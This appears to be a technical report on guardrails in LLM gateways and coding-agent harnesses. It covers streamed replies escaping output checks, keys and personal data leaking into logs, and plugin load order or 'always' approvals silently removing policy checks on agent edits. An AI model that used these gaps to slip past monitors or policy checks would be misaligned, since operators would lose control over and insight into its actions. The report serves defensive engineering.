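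On pass-through endpoints, DefenseClaw also limits the initial buffer to 1 MiB. Without a limit, a stream in which the gateway recognized little or no text could fill the server's memory. But when such a stream reaches the limit, DefenseClaw presumably releases it with little or nothing scanned, similar to LiteLLM's empty scans.

In the third design, the gateway checks the reply after sending it. Portkey's *Handle streaming output guardrails for client-side decisions* explains that the gateway forwards the pieces as usual, runs the guardrail on the full text after the "DONE" line and sends the verdict in one extra event. The gateway doesn't block, retry or fall back, even if the operator has configured those actions for ordinary replies. The application must then handle text that the user may already have read.

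Many applications may never receive the verdict. Portkey sends it only if the request sets a particular header to "false", and the default is "true". An application that stops reading at "DONE" would also miss it, and Anthropic's programming library can't access it. Portkey's sample code treats a missing verdict as a pass, so if a programmer copied that code but forgot the header, the application would approve every reply, including any that the guardrail had checked and failed.

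| Design | What the user may see before a block | Added delay | Who acts on a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold everything, then check | Nothing | The time the model takes to finish, plus the check | The gateway, which withholds the reply |
| Scan at intervals | Text from earlier scans, plus up to about 500 characters since the last one | The wait for the first 1,024 bytes, plus short scans | The gateway, which sends a block message and closes the stream |
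| Check afterwards and report | The whole reply | None before the text appears | The application, if it receives the verdict |

Like LiteLLM's logging-only mode, Portkey's design checks streamed answers but doesn't enforce the results. That may be enough for a guardrail that counts sentences, the example in Portkey's guide, but not for one that protects private data. *The Streaming Rollback Problem* (2026), on tianpan.co, quotes a warning from OpenAI's guardrails guide that when checks run alongside a stream, "violative content may briefly appear before guardrails trigger." MuleSoft's policy for Amazon Bedrock doesn't moderate streamed replies at all.

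Drupal's *Add streaming-aware guardrails that can buffer and evaluate content in real-time* proposes using patterns to mark where buffering starts and stops. This could avoid delaying the rest of the reply, but it would work only for content with a recognizable beginning, such as a phone number, and so usually not for bad medical advice.

### A block that looked like a dropped connection

Even if a gateway stops a stream in time, the application needs to know why. Issue 26387 on GitHub reports that LiteLLM 1.83.7 gave no reason when Bedrock Guardrails blocked a streamed reply. The connection ended, leaving the client with a partial or malformed response.

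LiteLLM's code for Bedrock signaled a block by raising an exception, which LiteLLM turns into a 400 error for a non-streamed reply. By the time the guardrail checked a streamed reply, however, LiteLLM had already sent a 200 status. Nothing in the streaming code caught the exception, so it cut off the stream and the reason for the block was lost.

The fault affected LiteLLM's default way of handling blocks. Operators could avoid it by turning on "disable_exception_on_block", because the code already caught the exceptions raised in that mode. This setting returns the guardrail's message as a normal reply.

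If a connection is cut before the "DONE" line or "message_stop" event arrives, the client can detect that the stream ended abnormally, but not why. The provider may have crashed, the network may have failed or a guardrail may have blocked the reply. A client that doesn't check for the closing event may present a partial answer as complete.

Some client libraries distinguish a broken stream from a finished one. Doofinder's *LlmComposer.Providers.Bedrock.HttpClient.StreamError* describes an error that the library raises if a Bedrock stream fails after it has started. The error prevents the application from mistaking a fragment for the full reply, but it doesn't show whether the cause was a block or an outage.

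Programs commonly treat a dropped connection as a temporary fault and try again, which is usually right. If a guardrail dropped the connection to block an answer, a retry may produce an acceptable one, but it also gives forbidden text another chance to get through. If a model writes a forbidden answer every time and the guardrail misses each one with an independent probability of 5%, the chance that at least one of four attempts gets through is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%.

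Gateways can also start another attempt after a stream breaks. The change list for LiteLLM 1.85.0 includes a fix that triggers fallbacks when a stream times out partway through. The fix applies to timeouts, not blocks, and the fallback rules in the previous section depend on that distinction.

The person who reported issue 26387 proposed catching the exception and sending an error event with the message "Violated guardrail policy", followed by the "DONE" line. LiteLLM has apparently fixed the silent cutoff, since LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails* now states that a violation ends the stream with the guardrail's block message. The release notes for LiteLLM 1.84.0 don't list a fix, and it is unclear which version first included one or whether LiteLLM adopted the proposed change.

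LiteLLM now also lets operators choose when Bedrock checks a stream. By default, it holds the whole reply until the check passes. Operators can instead let the text through and scan it once at the end, which LiteLLM describes as "detect-and-log, not prevention".

A third option scans after every fifth piece by default. Each scan pauses the stream and covers all the text so far. A reply of 100 equal pieces would need 20 scans, covering 10.5 times the length of the reply in total, and Bedrock charges by the amount of text. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* describes a similar tradeoff for another gateway, where a smaller buffer stops a bad reply sooner but requires more calls to the guardrail.

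LiteLLM can also run these scans in the background without pausing the stream. Text sent during a scan cannot be recalled, but LiteLLM delays the event that marks the end of the reply until the last scan finishes. An application that waits for this event before saving or acting on the reply still benefits from the check, but a person reading the reply as it streams may not.

### The delay from checking as the model writes

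Pattern filters are fast. Frost timed two ways of checking a 16,384-character reply on one computer. One rescanned all the text whenever a new piece arrived, while the other saved its progress.

| Characters per piece | Rescanning everything | Remembering progress |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 769.5 ms | 37.8 ms |
| 64 | 96.6 ms | 30.2 ms |
| 512 | 12.4 ms | 29.4 ms |

If a reply has *n* characters and each piece has *c*, rescanning reads about *n²/2c* characters in total, which is almost 17 million for this reply with eight-character pieces. Even so, 769.5 milliseconds over 2,048 pieces is less than 0.4 milliseconds per piece, which no reader would notice. The savings matter more to a gateway that handles thousands of streams at once. Frost founded the company whose product uses the filter, and nobody outside the company had reproduced the results.

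Language models that judge meaning take longer, but they can work while the main model is writing. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a guardrail that checks one sentence while the main model writes the next. The user sees each sentence only after it passes. The simulated replies averaged 160 tokens (word fragments), divided into 16 chunks, and each check took 36 milliseconds.

| When the check runs | Time added to the whole reply |
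|---|---|
| Once, after the full reply | 36 ms |
| After every chunk, with the model paused | 576 ms |
| After every chunk, while the model keeps writing | 36 ms at up to 160 tokens per second, 102.5 ms at 320 |

Checking output while the model is still writing works well as long as the guardrail is faster than the model. At 160 tokens per second, the model needs 62.5 milliseconds to write a ten-token chunk, so the 36-millisecond check finishes first. At 320 tokens per second, the chunk takes only about 31 milliseconds, and the model gets ahead of the guardrail.

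The 36 milliseconds for a single check at the end understates how long users wait, because it excludes the time taken to generate the reply. At 20 tokens per second, a 160-token reply takes eight seconds to generate. With sentence-by-sentence checks, the first ten-token chunk could appear after little more than half a second.

Other guardrails check every token. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports 22.2 milliseconds per token for a single stream on an H100 data-center GPU, so it would delay any model that writes more than about 45 tokens per second. Serving 64 streams at once raised the time only to 23.7 milliseconds. In *ADTGuard* (2026), another token-by-token guardrail increased the total time for a 1,000-token prompt and a 1,024-token reply from 19.3 to 21.7 seconds, or about 12%. The first token arrived after 127 milliseconds instead of 104.

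These delays would be acceptable in most chat applications and are much shorter than the wait for a full reply. But the figures come from the guardrails' own developers, who used different models and hardware, and most exclude the network delay of contacting an outside guardrail service. They therefore don't predict how long Straiker, DefenseClaw or Portkey would take.

### Missed detections and false alarms on partial text

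Accuracy is a bigger problem than delay, because a guardrail that classifies complete replies well can do badly on fragments. Yu and colleagues tested WildGuard-7B, a guardrail model designed for complete replies, on their own StreamSafe dataset. On full replies, its F1 score, which penalizes both missed detections and false alarms, was 95.4%. When they ran it after every sentence, it flagged 45.2% of the safe replies at least once.

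Repeated checks make false alarms more likely because any single check can stop the reply. If a guardrail wrongly flags 3% of safe fragments and its errors are independent, 16 checks will stop about 39% of safe replies. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) tests a token-by-token guardrail that counts a reply as unsafe only after two unsafe verdicts in a row. This rule reduces the effect of a single mistaken verdict but delays a correct block by at least one token.

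SentGuard did better than most of its competitors. Across five datasets, it detected an average of 90.5% of unsafe replies within the first two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe ones, though both rates varied widely between datasets. The unsafe replies it didn't detect that early are not necessarily all failures, since some may not become harmful until later.

| Guardrail and dataset | Unsafe replies detected within two sentences | Within six sentences | Safe replies flagged |
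|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard, Safe-RLHF | 98.3% | 99.7% | 15.2% |
| SentGuard, WildGuardTest | 88.7% | 94.4% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream, WildGuardTest | 52.8% | 67.3% | 4.0% |

Checking more often doesn't guarantee earlier detection. Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream was built for streaming and checks every token, yet on WildGuardTest it hadn't flagged almost a third of unsafe replies after six sentences. A gateway that relied on it would have released the first six sentences of those replies.

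Moderators judge partial replies better when they are trained on them. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Judgment to Interference* that moderators trained only on complete replies did worse on partial ones. Their own monitor, trained with labels for individual tokens as well as whole replies, achieved a macro F1 score (averaged over the safe and unsafe categories) of at least 0.95 after seeing an average of 18% of each reply. Yu and colleagues tested the effect directly by training SentGuard with and without partial replies. On WildGuardTest, including partial replies in training raised detection within two sentences from 61.3% to 88.7%.

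## Masked data and secrets that reappear in replies and logs

Output checks control what the user sees, but a gateway also sends copies of each request and reply elsewhere. The model provider receives the prompt, a log may record the prompt and reply, a trace store may record each step, and a cache may save the reply for reuse. Private data that is missing from one copy can still be present in another.

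### Confidentiality for each destination

The confidentiality property in the first section requires private data to reach only those entitled to it. To test a gateway against this property, an engineer has to state it separately for each destination. For a destination *d*, let *A(d)* be the set of private values that *d* may receive. On every run, the gateway's output to *d* must contain no private values outside *A(d)*.

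A company that doesn't want its model provider to see customers' details might choose these sets:

| Destination | Private values it may receive |
|---|---|
| Model provider | The company's key for that provider, but no customer details |
| User | Their own details and any records they may view |
| Log or trace store | None, because many employees can read it |
| Response cache | Only values that everyone who might get the cached reply may see |

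Another company might trust its provider with everything and worry only about its logs. In either case, the four properties are separate, so masking a name for one destination doesn't guarantee that the others are safe.

### The March 2026 logging incident

LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026), dated March 18, describes a high-severity fault that put secret keys in logs. Clients send their keys in a request's Authorization header. LiteLLM keeps the headers in an internal part of the request object for use during the call, and they are supposed to stay there.

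Some operators had written custom guardrails that returned the whole request object instead of a short result. LiteLLM logs each guardrail's response so that operators can see what the guardrail did. The code that prepared these responses for logging didn't remove the internal fields, so the logs included the request headers and the keys in them, in plain text.

Someone could see a key only if a custom guardrail returned the request object or something else that contained the secret fields, LiteLLM logged the response in the standard way, and that person had access to the resulting logs or traces. LiteLLM normally logged responses this way, and someone almost always has access to the logs, so exposure depended mostly on what the guardrail returned.

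Administrators with access to LiteLLM's spend logs, which record the cost of each request, could see the keys in LiteLLM's dashboard. Anyone with access to the company's OpenTelemetry traces (a common format for recording what software does), or to any other monitoring tool that received the guardrail data, could also see the keys there. The fault didn't let callers bypass the access check, but an employee who needed traces only to investigate slow requests could have found a working key in them.

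Each component's behavior was plausible. A guardrail that edits requests has to return the edited version, so returning the whole object is a natural design. Logging the response was reasonable because operators need evidence that a guardrail ran. The trace store kept the text it received and had no means of identifying one string as a key. The logger was designed on the assumption that a guardrail's response would contain only its findings, but nothing enforced this.

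LiteLLM recommends upgrading to version 1.82.3 or later. Its explanation of the cause implies that the logging code now strips the internal fields. Version 1.82.3 also introduces a feature, on by default, that removes keys and other credentials from all of the gateway's log output. It is unclear whether this feature was the fix or an additional protection.

Upgrading doesn't remove keys already saved in a trace store. LiteLLM advises operators who ran such guardrails to check which logs and traces they kept, replace any exposed keys and restrict access to the logs. It lists the incident's duration as unknown, so operators will have difficulty deciding how far back to look.

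The same headers had leaked a few months earlier because a different part of the logging code failed to mask them, and failed health checks could expose keys, according to Snyk's *Information Exposure Affecting litellm package, versions [,1.80.11)* (2026). LiteLLM fixed that in version 1.80.11. In April 2026, LiteLLM's *v1.83.10* listed another fix for keys leaking into error messages, logs and alerts. As long as the request object contains the headers, every piece of code that copies the object must remove them.

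Braintrust, which makes software that records traces of AI applications, had a similar fault in its add-on for LiteLLM. According to Braintrust's *litellm instrumentation may record provider credentials*, the add-on recorded the arguments of each LiteLLM call in the trace, including any provider key that an application passed as an argument. Keys that LiteLLM read from environment variables were not recorded because they were not in the arguments.

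Braintrust fixed this in version 0.28.0 by recording only arguments on a list of known safe ones. This is more robust than removing known secrets, because LiteLLM accepts arbitrary arguments, so no list of secret names could be complete, and a key missing from the list would be exposed. With a safe list, an omission only leaves a harmless detail out of the trace. Braintrust's search for affected traces still relies on a list of secret names and can miss others, so Braintrust warns that an empty result doesn't rule out exposure.

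### Replacing names and putting them back

Personal data is harder to handle than keys because the user often needs to see it in the reply. Reversible masking replaces each private value with a placeholder before the model call and restores it afterwards. In an example from LiteLLM's *PII, PHI Masking*, which uses Presidio, a user writes that their name is Jane Doe. The model receives "[PERSON]" instead of the name and answers "Hey [PERSON], nice to meet you!", and the user sees "Hey Jane Doe, nice to meet you!"

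To restore the name, the gateway needs a mapping from each placeholder to the original value. LiteLLM adds a random suffix to each placeholder so that two people named in the same prompt don't get identical ones. The mapping contains the data that the guardrail removed from the prompt. LiteLLM must keep it until the reply arrives and use it only for that reply.

The model also has to copy each placeholder exactly. A contributor to LiteLLM's Presidio integration found that models sometimes treated a placeholder's angle brackets as web markup and dropped them, leaving a fragment of the random suffix in the reply.

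That contributor, firestaerter3, in *fix(presidio): PII token round-trip masking/unmasking for Anthropic native API*, reported in March 2026 that LiteLLM masked Anthropic requests but never restored the original values in the replies. The pull request, number 23037, lists five defects:

| Defect | Effect on the reply | Status |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM looked up original values at the wrong positions | Wrong text in place of the original | LiteLLM fixed it in 1.83.10 |
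| One guardrail object saved the mapping and a second one needed it | Placeholders remained | By March 21, LiteLLM's main code kept the mapping with the request |
| A general guardrail function masked replies instead of restoring them | Placeholders remained | Unclear |
| The code for complete replies didn't recognize Anthropic's format | Placeholders remained | Apparently fixed by March 21 |
| The code for streamed replies didn't recognize Anthropic's format | Placeholders remained | Unclear |

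The first defect occurs when code uses character positions from the masked text to look up values in the original. Suppose Presidio turns "Ann called Bob about the order" into "<PERSON> called <PERSON> about the order". The second placeholder occupies characters 17 to 24 of the masked sentence, but in the original those characters are "bout the". The code saves "bout the" as the value to restore, and Bob's name is lost.

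The second defect involved two guardrail objects inside a single gateway, one for the request and one for the reply. Keeping the mapping with the request solves this only if every component passes the request data along. firestaerter3 found in an earlier pull request, *fix(presidio): handle Anthropic native SSE bytes in streaming unmask hook*, that LiteLLM's code for Anthropic replies discarded the mapping by building a new record that contained only the reply.

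A mapping kept with the request also works when a company runs several gateway servers, as long as the same server handles both the request and its reply. It could still fail if the provider stores the conversation between turns, because the model might repeat a placeholder from an earlier turn that isn't in the new request's mapping.

A placeholder in a streamed reply can arrive in two pieces, like the phone number in the previous section. The earlier pull request held back the whole reply until it was complete, while the one that eventually replaced it holds back only text that might be the start of a placeholder.

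The contributor closed pull request 23037 without merging it and split the work in two. The Presidio part, firestaerter3's *fix(presidio): PII token round-trip masking/unmasking*, was still open on March 22, and it is unclear whether LiteLLM merged it. LiteLLM fixed the position error with another contributor's change.

### Repairs that could expose data

Most of the five defects are functional failures that don't expose private data, since the user sees "<PERSON>" instead of a name. The proposed repairs were riskier for confidentiality, because code that restores private data can put it in the wrong place.

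Pull request 23037 and the first version of its successor both saved the mapping on the guardrail object. An automated reviewer pointed out that simultaneous requests normally share one guardrail object, so their mappings would mix. The random suffixes would usually keep one user's placeholders from matching another's, but the patch also tried to restore placeholders cut off at the end of a reply. If the cut removed the suffix, the remaining fragment could match another user's entry, and the gateway would insert that user's name. The contributor changed the successor to store the mapping only with the request.

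Pull request 23037 also searched replies for the random suffix alone, in case the model had dropped the rest of the placeholder. The reviewer warned that if a file name happened to contain the same characters, LiteLLM would write somebody's personal data into it. The successor left out this search.

Some operators use Presidio to mask private data in the model's replies rather than restore it. For them, the patch in the earlier pull request would have sent streamed Anthropic replies to the user unmasked and only logged a warning. NeuralTrust documents a similar gap with its own LiteLLM guardrail. LiteLLM discards the guardrail's changes to streamed replies unless the operator selects a mode that holds the reply.

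LiteLLM confirmed one exposure of personal data, which it fixed in version 1.82.3. In what it called an "edge case", Presidio's handling of Anthropic requests exposed private data in a response. LiteLLM didn't explain in the release note how this happened or who could see the data.

### A log with a masked prompt and an unmasked reply

Masking a prompt before the model call can make the answer useless. In *Mask PII at the gateway* (August 2026), Fernandes asked a model which state a phone number's area code belonged to. Presidio had replaced the number with a placeholder, so the reply was a request for the number.

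Some companies let the provider see the real data and mask only the logs. LiteLLM's logging-only mode for Presidio is meant to mask the logs without changing the request or the reply. But Fernandes, an engineer at WiLine, found that it changed the reply too. When a user asked which city an area code belonged to, the model answered correctly, but the user received "<LOCATION>" instead of the city's name.

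A second setting caused this. It controls whether Presidio scans prompts, replies or both. The default is both, and when Presidio scans replies, it masks them before they reach the user, even in logging-only mode. When Fernandes restricted the scan to prompts, the user got "San Francisco".

That change moved the problem to the log. The next day, Fernandes connected the gateway to Langfuse and asked about an invented customer (*Clean traces, untouched answers*). Langfuse stored the prompt with placeholders but the reply with the customer's name and email address, because the model had repeated them. LiteLLM's spend log omitted the prompt but contained the full, unmasked reply.

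| Setup in LiteLLM 1.96.2 | Prompt in Langfuse | Reply in Langfuse | Reply to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging-only, scanning prompts | Masked | Real data | Real data |
| Logging-only, scanning both | Masked | Masked | Masked |
| Fernandes's own logging hook | Masked | Masked | Real data |

Neither built-in setup both gave the user a normal reply and kept sensitive data out of the log. Fernandes wrote a hook that runs after the user has the answer and masks a copy of the prompt and reply for the logger. The hook needs a copy because the logger receives the same reply object as the user. Fernandes then checked one request and found the customer's name in the user's reply but not in the trace. This is good evidence that the hook works for the one model and log destination tested, with replies that weren't streamed.

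Even when logging-only masking works as documented, it covers only the logs of successful Chat Completions requests, so the prompt from a failed call may be logged unmasked.

The order of the steps matters too. In March 2026, LiteLLM merged michelligabriele's *fix(proxy): defer logging until post-call guardrails complete*. The title implies that LiteLLM could previously log a reply before the output guardrails had finished. Waiting is right for a guardrail that masks replies, because the log can then record the masked version. With reversible masking, however, waiting could put the real names in the log, because the last guardrail restores them just before the logger runs.

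Caches have a similar problem. Suppose a gateway masks names without random suffixes and looks up saved replies by the masked prompt. "Summarize Ann's test results" and "Summarize Bob's test results" then become identical. If Ann's request came first and the cache saved the reply after restoring her name, the person asking about Bob would get Ann's name and results. Saving the reply before restoration would keep out Ann's name but not her results, because the guardrail masked only the name. Random suffixes would prevent the two prompts from matching, but would make the cache almost useless for prompts that contain names.

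## Agent plugins whose load order decides whether policy is checked

The order of two steps could determine whether a customer's name was masked in LiteLLM's logs. In an agent harness, the software that runs a model's tools, order can determine whether anything checks an action before it happens. *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that made an edit its policy prohibited, even though the policy plugin was enabled and working and nobody had changed any code. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) instead examines updates that are safe alone but unsafe together.

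The study covers five released harnesses: DeepSeek Harness, OpenCode, Anthropic's Claude Code, LangChain's Deep Agents and Pi. The researchers read the source code of fourteen independently written plugins, eleven for DeepSeek Harness and three for OpenCode, and ran ten of them.

### A chain that stops at the first answer

In DeepSeek's harness, every capability is a plugin, including the models, the tools and the user interface. A plugin that controls tool calls registers a callback, a function that the harness runs before each call. The callbacks form a chain and, by default, run in the order they were registered. Each one can return an answer or pass the call to the next, and the first answer ends the chain.

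Governance and Tool Approval are plugins by different developers. Governance sends tool calls to a policy service for a decision. Tool Approval asks the operator whether to go ahead and doesn't pass the call to later plugins. If Governance loads first, the policy service receives the call before the operator is asked. If Tool Approval loads first, the operator's answer alone decides whether the call goes ahead, because Governance's callback never runs.

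A callback runs only if every callback ahead of it passes the call on. Six of the eleven DeepSeek Harness plugins contain approval code that ends the chain for the tools they cover. According to its documentation, Governance "intercepts every tool call", but it can't guarantee this because it doesn't control which callbacks run ahead of it.

Reordering the plugins in the configuration file doesn't help either, because DeepSeek Harness registers each plugin when that plugin's code finishes loading. Its base profile, which lists one plugin per row, states that "Row order carries no ...". The researchers recorded the callback order in 24 starts, and Tool Approval registered first every time, although the configuration listed Governance first.

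### The same settings with and without a policy check

Governance has an observe mode, which operators can use to calibrate a policy, and an enforce mode. In the main test of enforce mode, the agent proposed five edits. The policy would block one, allow two and escalate two to the operator, which was scripted. The operator approved the prohibited edit if asked. It approved one of the two allowed edits and one of the two escalated edits, and rejected the others.

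| Step in DeepSeek Harness | Edits the policy service evaluated |
|---|---|
| Ordinary start in observe mode | 0 of 1 |
| Observe mode, after the researchers put Governance first | 1 of 1 |
| After the documented switch to enforce mode | 0 of 5 |
| Ordinary start in enforce mode | 0 of 5 |
| After disabling and re-enabling Tool Approval | 5 of 5 |
| After the next switch | 0 of 5 |

When an operator changes a plugin's settings, the harness discards the running copy, creates a new one, and adds its callback to the end of the chain. The switch to enforce mode therefore moved Governance behind Tool Approval, and the prohibited edit went ahead once the operator approved it. Disabling and re-enabling Tool Approval moved that plugin to the end, so policy checks resumed. The final settings were the same in both cases, and only the history of changes differed.

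The ordinary starts probably matter more in practice than the switch, though the switch is the more surprising result. The researchers had to arrange a good load order before the switch could undo it. In another 32 starts using only the harness's public commands, the policy service missed edits every time, including in runs with extra processor or input/output load.

The operator got no warning, because both plugins were active and the plugin manager reported no problem. Governance still blocked a forbidden file read, since Tool Approval covered only edits in this test. An operator who tested the policy by asking the agent to read a forbidden file would have seen the policy work.

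Other plugin combinations had the same weakness. With Intutic as the policy plugin, the prohibited edit ran after approval in all six separate runs of the harness. Intutic's background program rewrites its settings, and replaying that rewrite alone moved Intutic behind Tool Approval. Another approval plugin, Edit Approval, caused the same loss on an earlier release.

A third approval plugin, AgentGuard, passes the call on after asking for approval, so the policy service evaluated all five edits whichever plugin came first. AgentGuard's code ends the chain when the plugin itself denies a call, but the tests didn't cover that case.

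### Checking that policy saw each action

Since the plugins appeared healthy, the researchers had to check each action separately. They collected the harness's record of the tool call, the operator's answer, the change to the file and the policy service's log, then matched these records by session, tool and full arguments. If an edit was approved and changed the file but had no policy record, it had run without a policy check.

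This inference depends on a complete policy log. When a missing entry could just mean that the decision wasn't recorded, the researchers labeled the result "unsupported" instead of "violated". The blocked file read was a useful control because it showed the policy service was running and recording decisions in the same process. Matching is also harder when an agent repeats a call, and the method's original validation did not include such repeats.

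A matched policy record contains the action's arguments, so it is stronger evidence than LiteLLM's header, which only lists the guardrails that ran. Xia and colleagues recommend checking after every restart or mode switch that an edit reaches the policy service.

Most of the tests replaced the model with a program that supplied fixed replies, so the harness received the same tool calls in every run, and any difference in coverage came from the operation under test. The harness, plugins and file changes were real, but these tests can't show whether a real model would take the affected path.

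The researchers therefore repeated some comparisons with live models, which chose their own actions. With Governance and Tool Approval, five models made 28 reads and 28 edits. The policy service evaluated all the reads and none of the edits.

In a longer task, a live model added a feature to another plugin's source code, and the researchers switched modes partway through. They accepted the work only if it passed all 390 of the plugin's existing tests. It passed both with the original pair of plugins and with a design that kept the policy service in the path. After the switch, the policy service evaluated none of the 19 edits and shell commands with the original pair, and all 44 with the other design. A second model also passed both times, though none of its 32 attempts with the original pair had a policy decision, so passing the tests doesn't show that the policy service checked the work.

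The researchers chose harnesses and plugins that would expose different designs, so the results don't show how common these failures are. Most of the evidence on callback order comes from one pair of plugins on developer previews of DeepSeek Harness, and later releases may behave differently. Most conditions ran in only two processes, which is enough to demonstrate a mechanism in software that behaved the same way each time, but not to estimate a failure rate.

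The operator was scripted even in the live-model runs, and nearly all the operations took place between edits, so the study provides little evidence about changing settings during an edit. The researchers also corrected some of their analyses after collecting the data, but the main results on the mode switch don't depend on those corrections.

### An "always" that removed the policy check

In OpenCode, another coding agent, the policy check disappeared without any change in load order. The Permission Reviewer plugin applies a policy to requests that OpenCode would otherwise put to the operator. OpenCode's *Permissions* lists three replies to such a request: "once", "always" and "reject". Replying "always" creates a lasting rule that allows similar actions in the project. The rule's proposed scope comes from the tool, and for some tools it is a wildcard that covers everything.

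In the study, one "always" reply saved a rule that allowed edits to any file. OpenCode then treated later edits as already approved, so it stopped asking for permission and Permission Reviewer received no requests to review. In all four processes, the next edit took effect unchecked even though the policy prohibited it. In two control processes, the operator replied "once" and the policy service evaluated every later edit. Revoking the saved rule restored the check. The check was also lost and restored in the same way when five live models generated their own edits.

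Permission Reviewer worked as documented, reviewing only requests that still needed an answer. The failure came from relying on it as the only policy check. An operator who replies "always" is asking not to be interrupted again, and may not know that the reply also stops the policy check.

### Three requirements that are easy to confuse

Whether a repair is good enough depends on what the operator needs. Xia and colleagues distinguish three requirements for enforce mode, each stricter than the one before:

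- **Prevention:** no prohibited edit takes effect.
- **Prior decision:** the policy service decides before any covered edit runs, and the harness enforces its prohibitions.
- **Full evaluation:** the policy service evaluates every edit that the agent proposes and the harness accepts as a tool call, even if something else rejects it.

| What happens to an edit | Prevention | Prior decision | Full evaluation |
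|---|---|---|---|
| A prohibited edit runs without a policy decision | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| A harmless edit runs without a policy decision | Met | Broken | Broken |
| The operator rejects an edit before the policy service receives it | Met | Met | Broken |

Checking every edit against the policy, including those the operator rejects, helps in calibrating the policy, even though rejected edits do no harm. If the policy would have allowed an edit that the operator rejected, it may be too loose, and a log without rejected edits would not show this.

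The researchers compared several repairs for DeepSeek Harness. They wrote all of them themselves except the first, which uses the harness's own approval question.

| Design | Edits evaluated after the switch | Edits evaluated on a fresh start | Cost or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harness asks the operator after the chain | 5 of 5 | 1 of 1 | Needs a non-default read-only mode |
| Governance always registers at the front | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | Untested with two plugins that both do this |
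| Tool Approval waits for Governance to register | All | All | Relies on a private field in the software |
| Governance changes mode without restarting | 5 of 5 | None | Keeps a good order but doesn't create one |
| Governance's code is repackaged as one module | 0 of 5 | 1 of 1 | Loads sooner but still moves at the switch |
| A separate policy check runs after the chain | 4 of 6 | Not tested | Misses edits that Tool Approval rejects |

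Two of these designs repair only one operation each. Changing mode without a restart keeps the existing order, so it helps only if Governance is already first. Repackaging lets Governance load sooner, but the next switch still moves it to the end of the order. A developer who tested either repair only on the operation it was designed for would conclude that the problem was solved.

The check after the chain meets the first two requirements but not the third. It prevented every prohibited edit in the test, and no edit ran before it was checked. But the operator had already rejected two of the six edits through Tool Approval, so those two never reached the policy service. This design would suit a company that only wants to stop forbidden edits, but not one that is calibrating its policy.

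Moving the operator's question to after the callback chain met all three requirements, as long as no other callback ended the chain before Governance ran. The change made the agent's work less convenient, because live models had to obtain wider permission even for edits that the policy allowed.

The repairs for OpenCode differed in similar ways. After the operator saved an "always" rule, the researchers tested ordinary edits and one edit that OpenCode's own configuration denied.

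| Design in OpenCode | Ordinary edits evaluated | Configuration-denied edit evaluated | What happens when policy escalates an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Reviewer also reviews already allowed edits | 6 of 6 | 0 of 1 | The operator is asked, even about edits that the policy allows |
| A check just before the tool runs | 6 of 6 | 1 of 1 | The edit is denied |
| ACP, an existing plugin | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 | The edit runs without a new question |
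| ACP, modified by the researchers | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | The operator is asked |

The expanded Permission Reviewer meets the prevention and prior-decision requirements but misses the edit that OpenCode denies, because that edit never reaches the stage where the plugin runs. The other three designs check earlier and meet all three requirements, but they handle escalations very differently. ACP as published evaluates everything, but it would not suit an operator who expects to be consulted about doubtful edits.

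OpenCode also documents a separate kind of policy that can deny an action after saved approvals have been applied. This is a sensible safeguard that could prevent actions matching a fixed pattern, such as a forbidden command, but it doesn't consult an outside policy service.

### A policy check that has lost track of its sources

A policy check can also run at the right time but lack the information it needs. Some policies depend on provenance, the record of where data came from. For example, a policy may forbid edits while the model is working from an untrusted web page, because the page could contain instructions aimed at the agent.

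Airlock, a plugin for DeepSeek Harness, labels each source as trusted or untrusted and keeps the labels in the running plugin's memory. When the researchers changed only where Airlock sent its logs, the harness replaced the running copy, and the new copy had no labels. The untrusted material was still in the conversation that the model received, but the new copy treated it as the user's own input, and an edit that the policy should have stopped went ahead.

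A second plugin, RiskProof, lost its records when it was switched from observe to enforce mode, as a comment in its code predicts. This counts as a failure only if a file read in observe mode should restrict the first decision in enforce mode, which is a requirement the researchers chose.

Long conversations create a different risk because the harness compacts them, replacing the earlier part with a summary and keeping the most recent part word for word. Airlock is supposed to preserve labels through compaction, and it did for sources in the summary. But newer releases of the harness had renamed the fields that describe which part of the history was replaced. Airlock still looked for the old names, so it lost the labels on sources in the part kept word for word. LLM-Rosetta lost pasted images for much the same reason.

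The researchers tested whether several versions of Airlock would still stop an edit based on an untrusted source. They also checked that each version allowed edits when no untrusted source was relevant.

| Version | After replacing the plugin's running copy | After compaction | After compaction, then replacement | Allows clean work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Airlock | Fails | Works for summarized sources only | Not tested | Yes |
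| Changes settings without restarting | Works | Not tested | Not tested | Yes |
| Reads the new field names | Not tested | Works | Fails | Yes |
| Rebuilds labels from the conversation history | Not tested | Works | Works | Yes |
| Saves labels in a separate journal | Not tested | Works | Works | Yes |
| Keeps no labels and refuses summaries it can't trace | Not tested | Works | Works | No |

Reading the new field names fixed the reported fault, but the plugin still kept the labels in memory and lost them the next time the harness replaced it. Rebuilding the labels from the history for each decision solved both problems. As with LiteLLM's reversible masking, keeping the information with the conversation or request is more reliable than keeping it inside one component.

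The version that rebuilds labels failed 41 of Airlock's 390 existing tests because the tests use simplified stand-ins for the harness, which lacked a function that the repair needs. The failures don't indicate a fault in the repair, but a developer who looked only at the test results would have preferred the version that loses its labels.

The version that keeps no labels stopped all eight edits it should have stopped, so it would have received a perfect score on a test that measured only prevention. But it also refused all four clean edits.

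### Approvals, repeated work and departed agents

Xia and colleagues also tested three relationships that don't involve a policy service, including whether an operator's answer takes effect before the action it concerns. Deep Agents can ask the operator about several tool calls together or about each call as it runs. Asking about each call worked in all nine test workflows. Asking about them together worked on the normal route but failed in four of six workflows on a more direct route to the tools. The tool ran before the operator had been asked in three of the four failures, and after the operator had refused in the other.

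The batched approach records the refusal as a message that a separate router has to act on. It fails because the direct route skips that router.

The second relationship concerned interrupted work. When Deep Agents saved the result of each tool call separately, it could resume after an approval without repeating anything. The researchers also built a version that grouped a finished edit with one awaiting approval, which LangChain's documentation warns against. On resuming, the agent repeated the finished edit, and after an approval the duplicate kept the program from compiling.

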